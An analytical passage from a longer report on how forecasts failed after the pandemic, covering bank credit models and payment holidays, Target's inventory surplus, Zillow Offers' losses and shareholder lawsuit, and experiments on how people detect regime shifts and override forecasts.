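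The researchers designed these repairs after the lockdown had begun, so an operator in March 2020 could not have had all of them ready. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that adding data on people's movements also made lockdown forecasts about 25% to 40% more accurate.

### Bank models and payment holidays

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. About 35% reported worse model performance, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). The sample was only 26 banks, so that is about nine banks, although the 26 held about 88% of British bank assets, according to *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021). The banks did not report how much worse their models had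 become, and some of the damage could not have shown up by August, because support from governments and lenders was keeping many borrowers from missing payments.

American credit scores show how this support could mislead a model. The CARES Act, a relief law of March 2020, let many people with mortgages or student loans suspend their payments. Lenders had to report these accounts as "current", the same status as accounts paid on time, so a borrower who couldn't pay might have the same record as one who was paying. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) cites a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they suspended payments. Lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current.

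Credit scores rose in 2020, most of all among borrowers with the lowest scores. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, attribute most of the rise to payment holidays and less of it to income support and lower spending. Income support and lower spending may have made some borrowers genuinely safer for a time, but nobody could tell from the score which ones.

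Lenders don't seem to have fully trusted the higher scores. The share of credit applicants with low scores who obtained a new account plunged early in the pandemic and stayed low, and banks reported stricter standards. Goodman and colleagues also found signs that people wanted less credit, so lenders' caution only partly explains why borrowing stayed flat.

The effect on scores outlasted the payment holidays. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, report that the share of Americans with subprime scores, defined as below 620, fell from about 23% to 18%. In the third quarter of 2023, subprime borrowers were behind on 15.2% of the money they owed on car loans, up from about 12% at the end of 2019. When the researchers grouped borrowers by their scores from late 2019 instead, the subprime figure was 10.4%. The rate for all borrowers was 3.5% under both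 groupings. Many of the more reliable subprime borrowers had moved to a higher category, which raised the rate among those who remained.

A lender that watched only its subprime loans could therefore have concluded that car borrowers were in much more trouble than they were. Many subprime consumers also moved up a credit score category in normal times. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study by the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, reports that 43% of subprime consumers did so during the pandemic, compared with 37% in the ten years before.

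Upstart is an American company whose AI model assesses borrowers for banks and investors. In *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*, its chief executive, Girouard (2022), wrote that default rates fell in 2020 with government support and rose again when that support ended in late 2021. He maintained that the model was better than ever at separating safe borrowers from risky ones, but he expected five of the quarterly groups of loans sold to institutional investors to earn less than their target. Some lenders and investors had already paused or cut back, and Upstart forecast a 25% fall in revenue in a single quarter.

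Girouard was defending his company's main product, but his distinction also mattered in 2008, when scores could rank borrowers by risk but forecasts of the overall default rate failed. He thought it unrealistic to expect a risk model to foresee policy changes. Upstart now publishes a separate index of the economy's effect on defaults. It stood at 1.50 in September 2026, meaning economic conditions were pushing defaults about 50% above their long-run average. The index separates the economy's effect from the ranking of borrowers, but lenders still have to guess what it will be while borrowers repay their loans.

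### The surplus of 2022

Target, one of the largest American retail chains, made its first expensive correction in the opposite direction. In the spring of 2020 it slowed or cancelled orders, mainly for clothing and accessories, and paid $216 million in cancellation fees in one quarter. Sales then rose to record levels. Over the next two years its stock of goods grew much faster than its sales:

| Date | Inventory | A year earlier | Increase |
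|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2021 | $15.0 billion | $12.7 billion | 18% |
| 29 January 2022 | $13.9 billion | $10.7 billion | 30% |
| 30 April 2022 | $15.1 billion | $10.5 billion | 43% |

Target (2022) reported that sales grew by only 4% in the three months to 30 April. At that quarter's rate of sales, its stock would have lasted about 74 days, compared with 57 a year earlier. Operating profit fell from 9.8% of revenue to 5.3%, partly because Target cut prices on goods that weren't selling and paid more for freight and labour. The surplus included kitchen appliances, televisions and outdoor furniture, and Target's *TGT Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) mentions that such bulky goods put extra strain on the supply chain. Target's shares lost nearly a quarter of their value on the day of the announcement.

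Target's executives expected a margin of about 5.3% again in the next quarter. Less than three weeks later, on 7 June, Target (2022) cut the forecast to about 2%. It planned to cut prices further and cancel orders, and said it was rapidly revising its sales forecasts.

Walmart told shareholders that month that it wished it had never had 20% of its enlarged inventory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facing huge inventory, Target cuts vendor orders, prices* (2022). In July it warned that operating profit for the year would fall by 11% to 13%. Rising food and fuel prices were leaving customers with less to spend on other things, and Walmart was marking down clothing to clear it.

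In April 2022, Amazon told investors that excess capacity in its warehouses and delivery network had added about $2 billion to its costs for the quarter compared with a year earlier. It had made many of the decisions to build 18 to 24 months before, in the first months of the pandemic boom.

### Forecasts, judgement and late shipments

The most direct evidence of a forecasting error at Target comes from its chief financial officer, Michael Fiddelke, who told the Associated Press that the company had excess stock in "some of the categories that we misforecast". A guidebook from the International Institute of Forecasters describes Target's automated demand-forecasting engine, and Target's *Solving for Product Availability with AI* says that the company has used machine learning for demand forecasting and inventory planning for several years. But Fiddelke did not say whether the error came from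 the software or the planners.

Executives had also chosen to carry more stock. Target's filings from 2021 mention "accelerating purchases" of some merchandise. That November, when inventory was almost 20% higher than a year before, Fiddelke told analysts the increase was an investment in being ready for the holidays. In March 2022 he said he felt "really good" about an increase of 30%. Executives had changed how they turned forecasts into orders, which would have raised inventory even if the forecasts had been right.

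Investors later sued Target for fraud, alleging that since June 2021 it had been buying home goods and other durable products without regard to what customers wanted. They relied on three former warehouse and store employees, one of whom had seen 50 to 100 trailers of goods waiting in a car park. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the case, *Perez v. Target Corporation*. It found no sign that the witnesses knew how Target decided what to buy, and their accounts were consistent with what Target had told the public about ordering early. Sales of home goods had also risen by 11% in 2021, after record growth in 2020. The court did not decide whether buying so much was sensible, because the case was about what Target told investors.

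Late shipments explain another part of the increase. Target attributed its higher inventory in January 2022 partly to goods delayed on their way from abroad, according to its annual report. Retailers who expect delays order early, for much the same reason that Cisco's customers ordered twice. If deliveries then speed up, the early orders and the late ones arrive together. Rising costs also meant that the same number of goods would have had a higher value.

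Many of the products Target cancelled orders for took nine months to produce. To have them in May 2022, its buyers had to order them around August 2021, when sales were still growing strongly. An automatic forecast based on those sales would probably have led to large orders, as would the judgment of most managers who remembered the empty shelves of 2020. The public evidence is consistent with a combination of an excessively high forecast and a deliberate decision to hold extra stock, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

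The evidence connecting Amazon's surplus to an algorithm is even weaker. According to Gizmodo, algorithms normally handle most of the company's logistics and predict demand for each item. But the decision to build a warehouse depends on total demand years ahead and on how much the company fears running out of space. Amazon could have ended up with the same empty buildings by choosing a large safety margin.

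### How soon the errors showed

| Forecast | When the outcome was known | When the trouble became visible |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries on the shelf | When a shopper looked for the item | Mid-March 2020 |
| French electricity demand | Almost immediately | The first days of the lockdown |
| Credit risk | Months later, or after a payment holiday | Economists warned in 2020 and 2021, and late payments rose from late 2021 |
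| Target's orders | About nine months after the order | Rising stock in late 2021, a profit shortfall in May 2022 |

Instacart and EDF quickly noticed that their forecasts had become less accurate. They could check each prediction soon after making it, because Instacart's shoppers reported whether they had found each item and EDF could compare French electricity demand with its forecast every half hour. Both companies could also act on what they learned, since a grocery service can hide an item within the hour and an electricity producer can change the next day's plan.

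Outcomes took much longer to appear in lending, yet the warnings came before the losses. Federal Reserve economists knew without waiting for defaults that payment records were less reliable, because the law had changed what "current" meant. In April 2021, while delinquency was still very low, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the rise in credit scores would probably reverse once support ended, but they could not say by how much.

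Target's managers received daily sales figures and could see inventory growing, but after a year of shortages, full warehouses looked like success. The mistake became obvious only when customers stopped buying the goods, which Target already owned by then.

### Repairs and what they gave up

After a shock, analysts have to decide how much the strange data should count. Suppose a shop sold 100 garden chairs a month in 2019 and 150 a month in 2020 and 2021. At the start of 2022 it has to order for the next nine months, and it forecasts sales by averaging its records:

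| Data used | Monthly forecast | If demand stays at 150 | If demand returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 only | 150 | No error | 450 chairs too many |
| All three years | 133 | 150 too few | 300 too many |
| All three, with 2020 and 2021 at half weight | 125 | 225 too few | 225 too many |
| 2019 only | 100 | 450 too few | No error |

Forecasters who drop the pandemic data assume that the old conditions will return, while those who use only recent data assume that the new ones will last. Using a longer window or giving the pandemic data less weight reduces the worst error but guarantees some error whether or not the old conditions return. Forecasters can't tell from sales records which assumption is right, because demand for chairs in 2022 depends on whether people go back to spending their money elsewhere.

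A model trained on a short window of data also can't learn much about weekly habits, let alone long-term trends. Ten days, the most that Instacart used, include each day of the week only once or twice. Instacart's machine learning director described this as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. Frequent retraining also requires outcomes that arrive quickly, which a mortgage lender doesn't have.

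Adapting quickly to new conditions helped EDF's next-day forecasts, but it can make longer-range forecasts worse when the change is temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested year-ahead forecasts of French and German demand. One method carried the latest level of demand forward, so its forecasts from spring 2020 started at the lockdown level and stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year, although demand soon recovered.

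The researchers also tried marking the lockdown dates in the data so the model could treat lockdowns as a separate effect. The model estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, and its forecasts for other periods stayed near pre-pandemic levels. This method keeps the 2020 data without letting them distort normal months. But the version they tested used the actual dates of later lockdowns, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

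People can correct forecasts by hand as soon as such news arrives, as EDF's experts did. This works best when a few people are responsible for a few important numbers. Nobody can review hundreds of millions of grocery predictions an hour, so Instacart's staff adjusted thresholds for whole groups of items. Lenders can make a similar adjustment by relying less on a doubtful input. The head of Upgrade, an online lender, said the company was giving credit scores less weight because they had become inflated, according to Financial Advisor's *Credit scores got a boost in pandemic but lenders should be wary*. But giving the scores less weight also makes it harder to tell good borrowers from bad.

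Retail Dive reports that Target later named better demand forecasting and machine learning among its supply chain priorities. Its June 2022 plan also included measures that would help whatever the forecast was. Target rented extra storage near American ports and worked with suppliers to shorten distances and lead times. Spare storage costs money even when empty, and nearby suppliers may charge more than distant ones, but these measures let buyers wait longer before they commit to orders.

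## Zillow Offers and its house price forecasts, 2018 to 2021

Zillow runs an American property website, best known for the Zestimate, its automated estimate of what a house is worth. In April 2018 it began buying houses through a new service, Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to owners who asked for one. Zillow then repaired and resold the houses it bought. The industry calls companies that do this iBuyers, or instant buyers. Like Target, Zillow had to commit money to inventory months before it knew what customers would pay. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the service, having paid more for thousands of houses than it expected to get back.

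### Today's value and the resale price

The Zestimate is a valuation of a house at today's prices. Zillow Offers also needed a forecast, because Zillow could resell a house only after repairing it and finding a buyer. On the day of the closure, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business had needed accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead, according to Jaeger (2026), in *Brief in Opposition*, a court filing for shareholders who sued the company. The valuation and the forecast are related like this:

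resale price = value today × (1 + price growth until the sale)

Zillow could misjudge a house's current value or how much prices would grow. An error in current value usually affects a single house, for example because the house next door is poorly maintained. If a company buys 1,000 houses and its valuations are typically off by 5%, some too high and some too low, the average error is only about 5% / √1,000, or 0.16%, provided the errors are independent. An error in forecasting price growth affects every house the company buys that month, so buying more houses doesn't reduce it. Mortgage lenders could likewise spread the risk of one borrower's bad luck across many loans, but not the risk of a national slump.

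Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of its pricing analysts, according to the investors' complaint, which a district judge summarized in an order filed with the Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2025). In 2021 it introduced the "neural Zestimate", which estimates a house's value from its features, its location and the state of the local market. A better estimate of what a house is worth now may do nothing to improve the forecast of its later price. The lead investor, Jeremy Jaeger, testified that he trusted the Zestimate, but the judge noted that this did not show whether he thought it could anticipate future prices.

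The delay between a forecast and its outcome was usually a few months. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found from sales records for 2013 to 2018 that iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and about three quarters within six.

### A target of two percentage points

Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of break-even on the houses it resold. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its lawyers explained that the company limited its profit on each house to attract as many sellers as possible, since owners would go elsewhere if its offers were too low.

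An invented example shows how small a margin this left. Zillow expects to resell a house for $400,000 and offers its owner $385,000. It deducts a 7% fee from the offer, within the range Buchak and colleagues report for iBuyers, so the owner receives about $358,000. Repairs cost $11,000. Interest, tax, insurance and upkeep cost $1,400 a month for five months, and selling the house costs 5% of the resale price.

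| | Forecast correct | Price 3% lower | Price 7% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale price | $400,000 | $388,000 | $372,000 |
| Payment to the owner | $358,000 | $358,000 | $358,000 |
| Repairs | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Holding costs | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Selling costs | $20,000 | $19,400 | $18,600 |
| Profit or loss | $4,000 | −$7,400 | −$22,600 |
| As a share of the resale price | 1.0% | −1.9% | −6.1% |

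The profit disappears if the price is just over 1% below the forecast, and the loss exceeds two percentage points if the price is a little over 3% below. An error in predicted growth alone can easily be that large. If the forecast assumes that prices will rise 1% a month for five months but they stay level, it will be about 5% too high, even if the valuation was perfect.

A three-month delay in selling a house adds $4,200 in holding costs, which is more than the expected profit, and pushes the sale further into a period that is harder to forecast. An empty house can also develop problems such as a roof leak that nobody notices until it has done serious damage.

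### Owners who know more than the buyer

Valuation errors average out only if owners are equally likely to accept offers that are too high or too low. But owners often know about flaws, such as a damp basement or a noisy street, that the buyer's software doesn't account for. Owners who know their house is worth less than the offer have more reason to accept it, a problem economists call adverse selection.

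Suppose that 100 houses look identical to the model, which values each of them at $400,000. In fact 50 are worth $420,000 and 50 are worth $380,000, so the model is exactly right on average. The company offers $400,000 for each. All 50 owners of the worse houses accept. Of the owners of the better houses, only ten accept, because they have to move quickly. The company has bought 60 houses worth an average of

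(50 × $380,000 + 10 × $420,000) / 60 ≈ $386,700

The company has therefore overpaid by about $13,300 per house, or 3.3% of its offer. A backtest on ordinary house sales would not reveal the problem, because it would test the model on all kinds of houses, while the company mainly buys the ones the model overvalues.

Buchak and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, where iBuyers were active. Their records covered about 6,000 iBuyer purchases. Sellers accepted about 3.6% less than similar houses sold for in the same area at the same time, a discount of roughly $9,000. In return, they avoided a listing process that took an average of 91 days. The iBuyers resold the houses for about 5% more than they had paid, before the cost of repairing, holding and selling them.

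A simple formula using recorded features such as size, age and location explained more than 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' transactions, compared with 68% for other sales. This suggests that ordinary buyers and sellers considered things that iBuyers' software missed. The iBuyers also avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value by formula, which might have been ordinary caution about large errors in either direction. They earned their lowest returns on hard-to-value houses, which is stronger evidence of adverse selection because random errors would make returns more variable without lowering the average.

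To measure the problem's effect, the researchers built a mathematical model of a housing market and fitted it to these data. When they removed the iBuyers' ability to tell good houses from bad ones that looked alike, the iBuyers' share of sales fell from roughly 5% to just above 1%. A slower dealer in the model that valued every house perfectly had almost no business, because owners were paying for speed. In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes that a valuation error of just above 5% attracts enough owners of overpriced houses to make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

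In the model, iBuyers also do badly when houses are selling fast. An owner who can find an ordinary buyer within a month has little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale. In the example above, the ten hurried owners of better houses would drop out, and the company would overpay by $20,000 on every house it bought. When the researchers simulated a market where houses typically sold in about 30 days, iBuyers almost disappeared, and about 80% of the houses they judged good and bought were bad.

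In June 2021 the typical house found a buyer in less than 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that Zillow was expanding in conditions that favoured adverse selection, though they decline to speculate about why. Stanford GSB reported that another of the researchers, Amit Seru, was not surprised by the outcome. The group published the first version of its paper in December 2020, eleven months before the closure, but wrote its explanation of the closure afterwards. Its data end in 2018, so its account of 2021 rests on a simulation and not on Zillow's own purchases. Nobody has published figures showing how much of Zillow's loss came from hidden defects and how much from the growth forecast.

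### The 2021 timeline

In the spring of 2021 Zillow's offers were too low. House prices were rising at an unprecedented rate, and owners could get more from other iBuyers or on the open market. In May, according to Jaeger, the company publicly acknowledged that it had to price homes more accurately to grow.

Owners eagerly accept offers that are too high, so the company's purchases surge at once, but its losses come only when it resells the houses. For a few months, a company that is overpaying can therefore look as if it has improved its pricing. A company whose offers are too low loses business, though it tends to earn more than planned on the few houses it does buy.

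On 5 August Zillow reported that it had bought about twice as many houses in the second quarter as in the first. Its finance chief told investors that better pricing models had "sharpened our offer strength" and driven the increase. One securities analyst wrote that the "updates seem to be working". Zillow had owned many of the houses for only a few weeks, so neither he nor the analyst could yet tell from resales whether the new offers were too high.

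Purchases then grew even faster. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, adding 6,648 to its stock. Zillow Group (2021) reported $1.17 billion in revenue from the houses it sold, an average of about $387,000 each. At that price, the added houses would be worth about $2.6 billion.

Zillow could not repair and resell houses as fast as it bought them. The division that included Zillow Offers had revenue of $1.2 billion for the quarter, below the forecast of about $1.45 billion that the company had given investors. Zillow attributed the shortfall mainly to its limited capacity to repair and sell houses. Because of the backlog, it would hold some houses for longer than planned while growth in house prices was slowing.

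On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it had stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, and blamed the backlog and shortages of labour and supplies. Two weeks later the investment bank KeyBanc reported that about two thirds of the houses Zillow was selling were listed for less than it had paid. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 houses to investment firms for roughly $2.8 billion.

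The next day Zillow announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet finished buying, much as Cisco kept receiving parts after it knew it had too many. In total, the expected losses came to as much as $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or about $32,000 each.

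The house-buying division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter of 2021, bringing its loss for the first nine months of the year to $539 million. Piskorski puts Zillow's total losses at nearly $900 million. The division had also lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, long before the surge in purchases, so Zillow Offers had never shown that it could earn a profit after overheads.

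Zillow had some evidence that its offers might be too high before the resale results came in. Its purchases had doubled in three months, which was a reason to check. Asking prices were another early sign, since Zillow had to set them before it could sell a house. Its lawyers point out that analysts had reported its trouble with forecasting prices seven times before November and the share price had not reacted. They argue that this shows investors already knew about the problem, but it also implies that Zillow's managers could have known. The investors reply that the earlier reports covered only some houses in some places, and that KeyBanc was the first to show how widespread the overpayment was.

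### Unpredictable prices and Project Ketchup

Management said that nobody could have forecast prices well enough. In Zillow Group's announcement, Barton said that the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding Zillow Offers would make the company's earnings too volatile.

The investors blame a decision by Zillow's managers. They allege that the company had fallen behind other iBuyers and in March 2021 launched a secret programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. They say that under the programme staff overrode the pricing algorithm by adding a percentage, called an overlay, to its figure. Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022), a summary of an early ruling in the case, puts the alleged overlays at 400 to 800 basis points, or 4% to 8%. In a later order the district judge described the allegation as an increase of up to 7%. The complaint relies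 partly on former Zillow employees, and no court has yet decided whether their account is true.

For the $400,000 house in the example, an overlay of 400 basis points would raise the offer by $15,400 and turn the expected profit of $4,000 into a loss of about $10,300. With an overlay of 800 basis points, the loss would be about $24,600, or 6.2% of the resale price. If the model's figures were accurate, either overlay would have taken Zillow outside its target even if the market had not changed.

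But the model's figures may have been too low. In its 2026 petition, Zillow Group told the Supreme Court that because prices were rising rapidly, it had adjusted its offers to avoid paying sellers too little. When growth slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark", and Zillow paid more for houses than it could later sell them for. This explanation is more specific than the one Barton gave in November 2021, and in it Zillow concedes that its own adjustments contributed to the loss.

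For example, if the model assumes level prices for the next four months but prices rise 1.5% a month, its resale price forecasts will be about 6% too low, and a 6% overlay will correct them. If prices then stop rising, the model's assumption becomes correct and the company overpays by the full amount of the overlay. By Zillow's account, the company corrected its forecasts for one set of conditions and kept the correction after those conditions had changed.

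Both sides therefore agree that people raised the offers above what the algorithm produced, and that by the summer the offers were too high. The investors say the purpose was to buy more houses, while Zillow says it was to keep up with prices. The two sides also disagree about what Zillow should have told its shareholders.

The district judge noted that Zillow had reported overpaying by an average of 5% to 7%, about the size of the alleged overlays. This suggests that the overlays account for much of the loss, but it doesn't settle the dispute about their purpose, because a correction that was no longer needed would have produced the same overpayment as a deliberate subsidy.

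Other evidence suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's losses. According to Buchak and colleagues, house prices were still rising in most places during 2021, which should have helped any company that owned thousands of houses. Zillow lost money because prices rose more slowly than it had assumed when making its offers. Other iBuyers seem to have bought fewer houses in late 2021, when many observers already doubted that the boom would last. Zillow's own lawyers describe growth as its priority, and the investors cite a target of 5,000 purchases a month. Zillow may have wanted accurate offers as well as more houses, though, and in the spring higher offers would have served both aims.

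Zillow's internal records could show which aim mattered more. If staff were correcting the model, the overlays should have been larger in cities where prices were rising faster, and should have shrunk when growth slowed. If they were mainly trying to buy more houses, the overlays would have depended on how far purchases were behind target. The investors say the overlays applied across the whole system, which would favour their explanation if they can prove it.

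The investors also allege that under Project Ketchup Zillow reduced both the repairs it ordered on each house and the rates it paid contractors, and that many contractors then took fewer jobs or refused them altogether. If so, Zillow caused part of the backlog it had blamed on shortages in the wider economy. Both explanations could be true, because contractors in short supply can more easily turn down badly paid work.

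By either account, Zillow's staff did not follow the model blindly. The company says they distrusted its figures and put too much faith in continued price growth. The investors say executives privately doubted the forecasts throughout the year, and managers paid more than the model supported because they wanted the houses. The model was partly at fault if its figures lagged behind the market in the spring, since that gave people a good reason to intervene. But people chose to keep buying at the higher prices, and to buy three times as many houses as they were selling, before they had evidence that the new offers were sound. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* argues that the pricing models improved in 2021, though not by enough to save the business.

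### The shareholder lawsuit

Investors sued Zillow in 2021, claiming that it had misled them that August. They say the company credited better models for its growth without mentioning the overlays, and described savings on repairs as durable when they came from cutting work and pay.

In December 2022 the district court in Seattle allowed most of the case to proceed. It dismissed claims based on one statement because the law protects certain forecasts that companies make about their own business. It found the other allegations plausible, including the claim that senior executives knew about Project Ketchup or were reckless. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if they were true.

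In August 2024 the same court allowed Jaeger to represent everyone who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money as a result of the alleged deception. Zillow appealed. Its share price had barely moved after the August 2021 statements, so the investors argued that the statements had stopped it from falling, and they used the falls that October and November as evidence. Zillow objected that its announcements in those two months did not mention overlays or cuts to repairs. It argued that the market's reaction to those announcements therefore could not show how investors would have reacted to hearing about either in August.

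The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument on 26 September 2025. Its three judges agreed that the later announcements had revealed new information about how Zillow's pricing problems threatened the business. In August 2021 Zillow had reported progress with its models, and three months later it closed the service because it could not forecast prices accurately. The judges considered these statements "matched enough" for the investors to sue as a group. They did not decide whether Zillow had misled anyone, and their decision does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the court declined to rehear the case.

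Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to take the case (No. 25-1365), arguing that the Ninth Circuit had made it far too easy for shareholders to sue as a group and that companies would feel forced to settle weak claims. Its supporters included former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). The court denied the petition on 5 October 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The denial leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but is not a ruling on the investors' claims. As of August 2026, the trial was due to begin in September 2027.

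A verdict might not establish why Zillow lost so much on its houses, even if the investors win. A jury could find that the company should have told shareholders about the overlays while believing that they began as a sensible correction. Jurors who think Zillow bought recklessly could also find the August statements accurate.

### Opendoor's losses in 2022

Opendoor, another large iBuyer, was exposed to the same slowdown in 2021 but kept buying houses after Zillow stopped. This suggests that the market alone didn't force Zillow out, and that Zillow's own pricing, pace of buying or repair backlog contributed.

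Opendoor had a similar problem a year later. It wrote down its houses by $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, after a steep rise in mortgage rates had weakened demand. That was nearly twice Zillow's write-down of $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, and about the same as the $569 million Zillow had expected to lose over two quarters. An iBuyer could therefore lose very large sums without anything like Project Ketchup.

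The write-downs don't show which company forecast prices more accurately. A company that owns more houses will have a larger write-down for the same percentage error, and Opendoor's came after a harsher change in the market. Both companies were vulnerable because they owned thousands of houses bought at prices based on forecasts for the following months.

Zillow and Opendoor also had different reasons to continue. Zillow's website and advertising business earned $130 million before tax in the quarter when house-buying lost $422 million, so closing Zillow Offers protected a profitable company. Opendoor could not stop buying and selling houses without giving up most of its revenue, so its survival is weak evidence that the business was sound. Piskorski's figures for Columbia Business School show that Opendoor, like Zillow, generally lost between 5 and 15 cents on each dollar of revenue. Redfin,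 a property website that also bought houses, shut down its programme in 2022.

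## Why people keep trusting a forecast after conditions change

Case histories rarely show why people kept trusting a forecast, because managers usually explain their decisions only after the loss. Researchers have therefore studied the question in companies' forecasting records and in experiments where they control when conditions change. They have found that people keep relying on some failing forecasts but also abandon good ones too soon.

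### Judging when a process has switched

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had people watch a computer draw coloured balls from one of two bins. One bin held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. Every round began with the red bin, and before each draw the computer might switch permanently to the blue one. Participants could see the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each bin, so they had enough information to calculate the probability that a switch had happened.

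The same blue ball can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a switch before each draw is 20%, the red bin is 90% red and the blue bin is 90% blue. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the chance of a switch is 2% and each bin has only 60% of its main colour, the probability is

0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

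Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the signal they see and too little to the system that produced it, a tendency they call system neglect. Someone who reacts in much the same way in every system will react too little where changes are common and signals are clear, and too much where changes are rare and signals are noisy.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. In the most changeable system with the clearest signals, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisiest system, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by 2. People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 systems, and a statistical model fitted to their answers showed the predicted neglect. The neglect was strongest in the early rounds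 but persisted through all 18. In a second experiment, the researchers chose sequences of balls for which the correct answer was nearly the same in every system. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between systems still went in the predicted direction, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they would have under the best strategy, which is to predict blue once a switch is more likely than not. On average, students first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was 90% in the most changeable and clearest system, and 11% in the most stable and noisiest one.

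These two averages somewhat exaggerate the bias. In the changeable system, a single blue ball raises the probability well past 50%, so even a perfect observer would first predict blue at 75% or more. In the noisy system, some students may have occasionally guessed blue only because 40% of the balls in the red bin were blue. The same pattern appeared in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a brain-imaging study of 30 people published in *eLife*.

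Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, tested system neglect in a task closer to business. Students forecast demand one period at a time while the researchers varied the size of temporary and lasting changes. The best method is exponential smoothing, and the best weight for the latest error is

2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), with W = c² / n²

where c is the size of the lasting changes and n the size of the temporary ones. If there are no lasting changes, the weight is zero and the forecaster should ignore every error.

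Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, describe a repeat of two of the six original conditions with 274 students at two universities. The original study had 43 students in each of these conditions. The table shows the weight that students gave to the latest error:

| Conditions | Best weight | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting changes | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
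| Large lasting changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Kremer and his co-authors found that students forecasting demand overreacted when it was stable and underreacted when it was unstable. These errors reduced accuracy more in stable conditions, where the students were responding to random variation.

The underreaction is too small to explain why a company would keep using an old forecast for months. A forecaster who gives the latest error a weight of 0.70 closes 70% of the gap between the old forecast and the new level after one period, and 97% after three. But the students saw each outcome before forecasting again, and they had no stock to pay for or colleagues to persuade.

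### Overrides in four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could then override it. On average, overrides made forecasts more accurate in three of the companies. Large overrides tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Downward overrides were much more likely to help than upward ones.

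An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives more detail. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products and forecast monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The errors below are medians, as a percentage of actual sales:

| Overrides | Software's error | Error after override | Overrides in the wrong direction |
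|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The manufacturers' typical upward override helped a little, but some of these overrides were so far off that they raised the average error from 29% to 40%. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, sales exceeded the software's figure slightly less than half the time, which is a little worse than chance.

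At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward overrides were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, probably because planners make large changes when they have definite information, such as a planned promotion. Planners may have made many of the small changes in response to patterns that were not there. The researchers cite experiments in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the adjustments were costing them money.

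Planners often recognized a fall in demand but underestimated it. Nearly half of their downward overrides were in the right direction but too small. Planners also tended to stay too optimistic after a mistake. At the manufacturers, 43% of upward overrides made just after an override in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, compared with 34% of all upward overrides. Zillow's staff made a similar error on a larger scale when they kept raising offers after house price growth had slowed.

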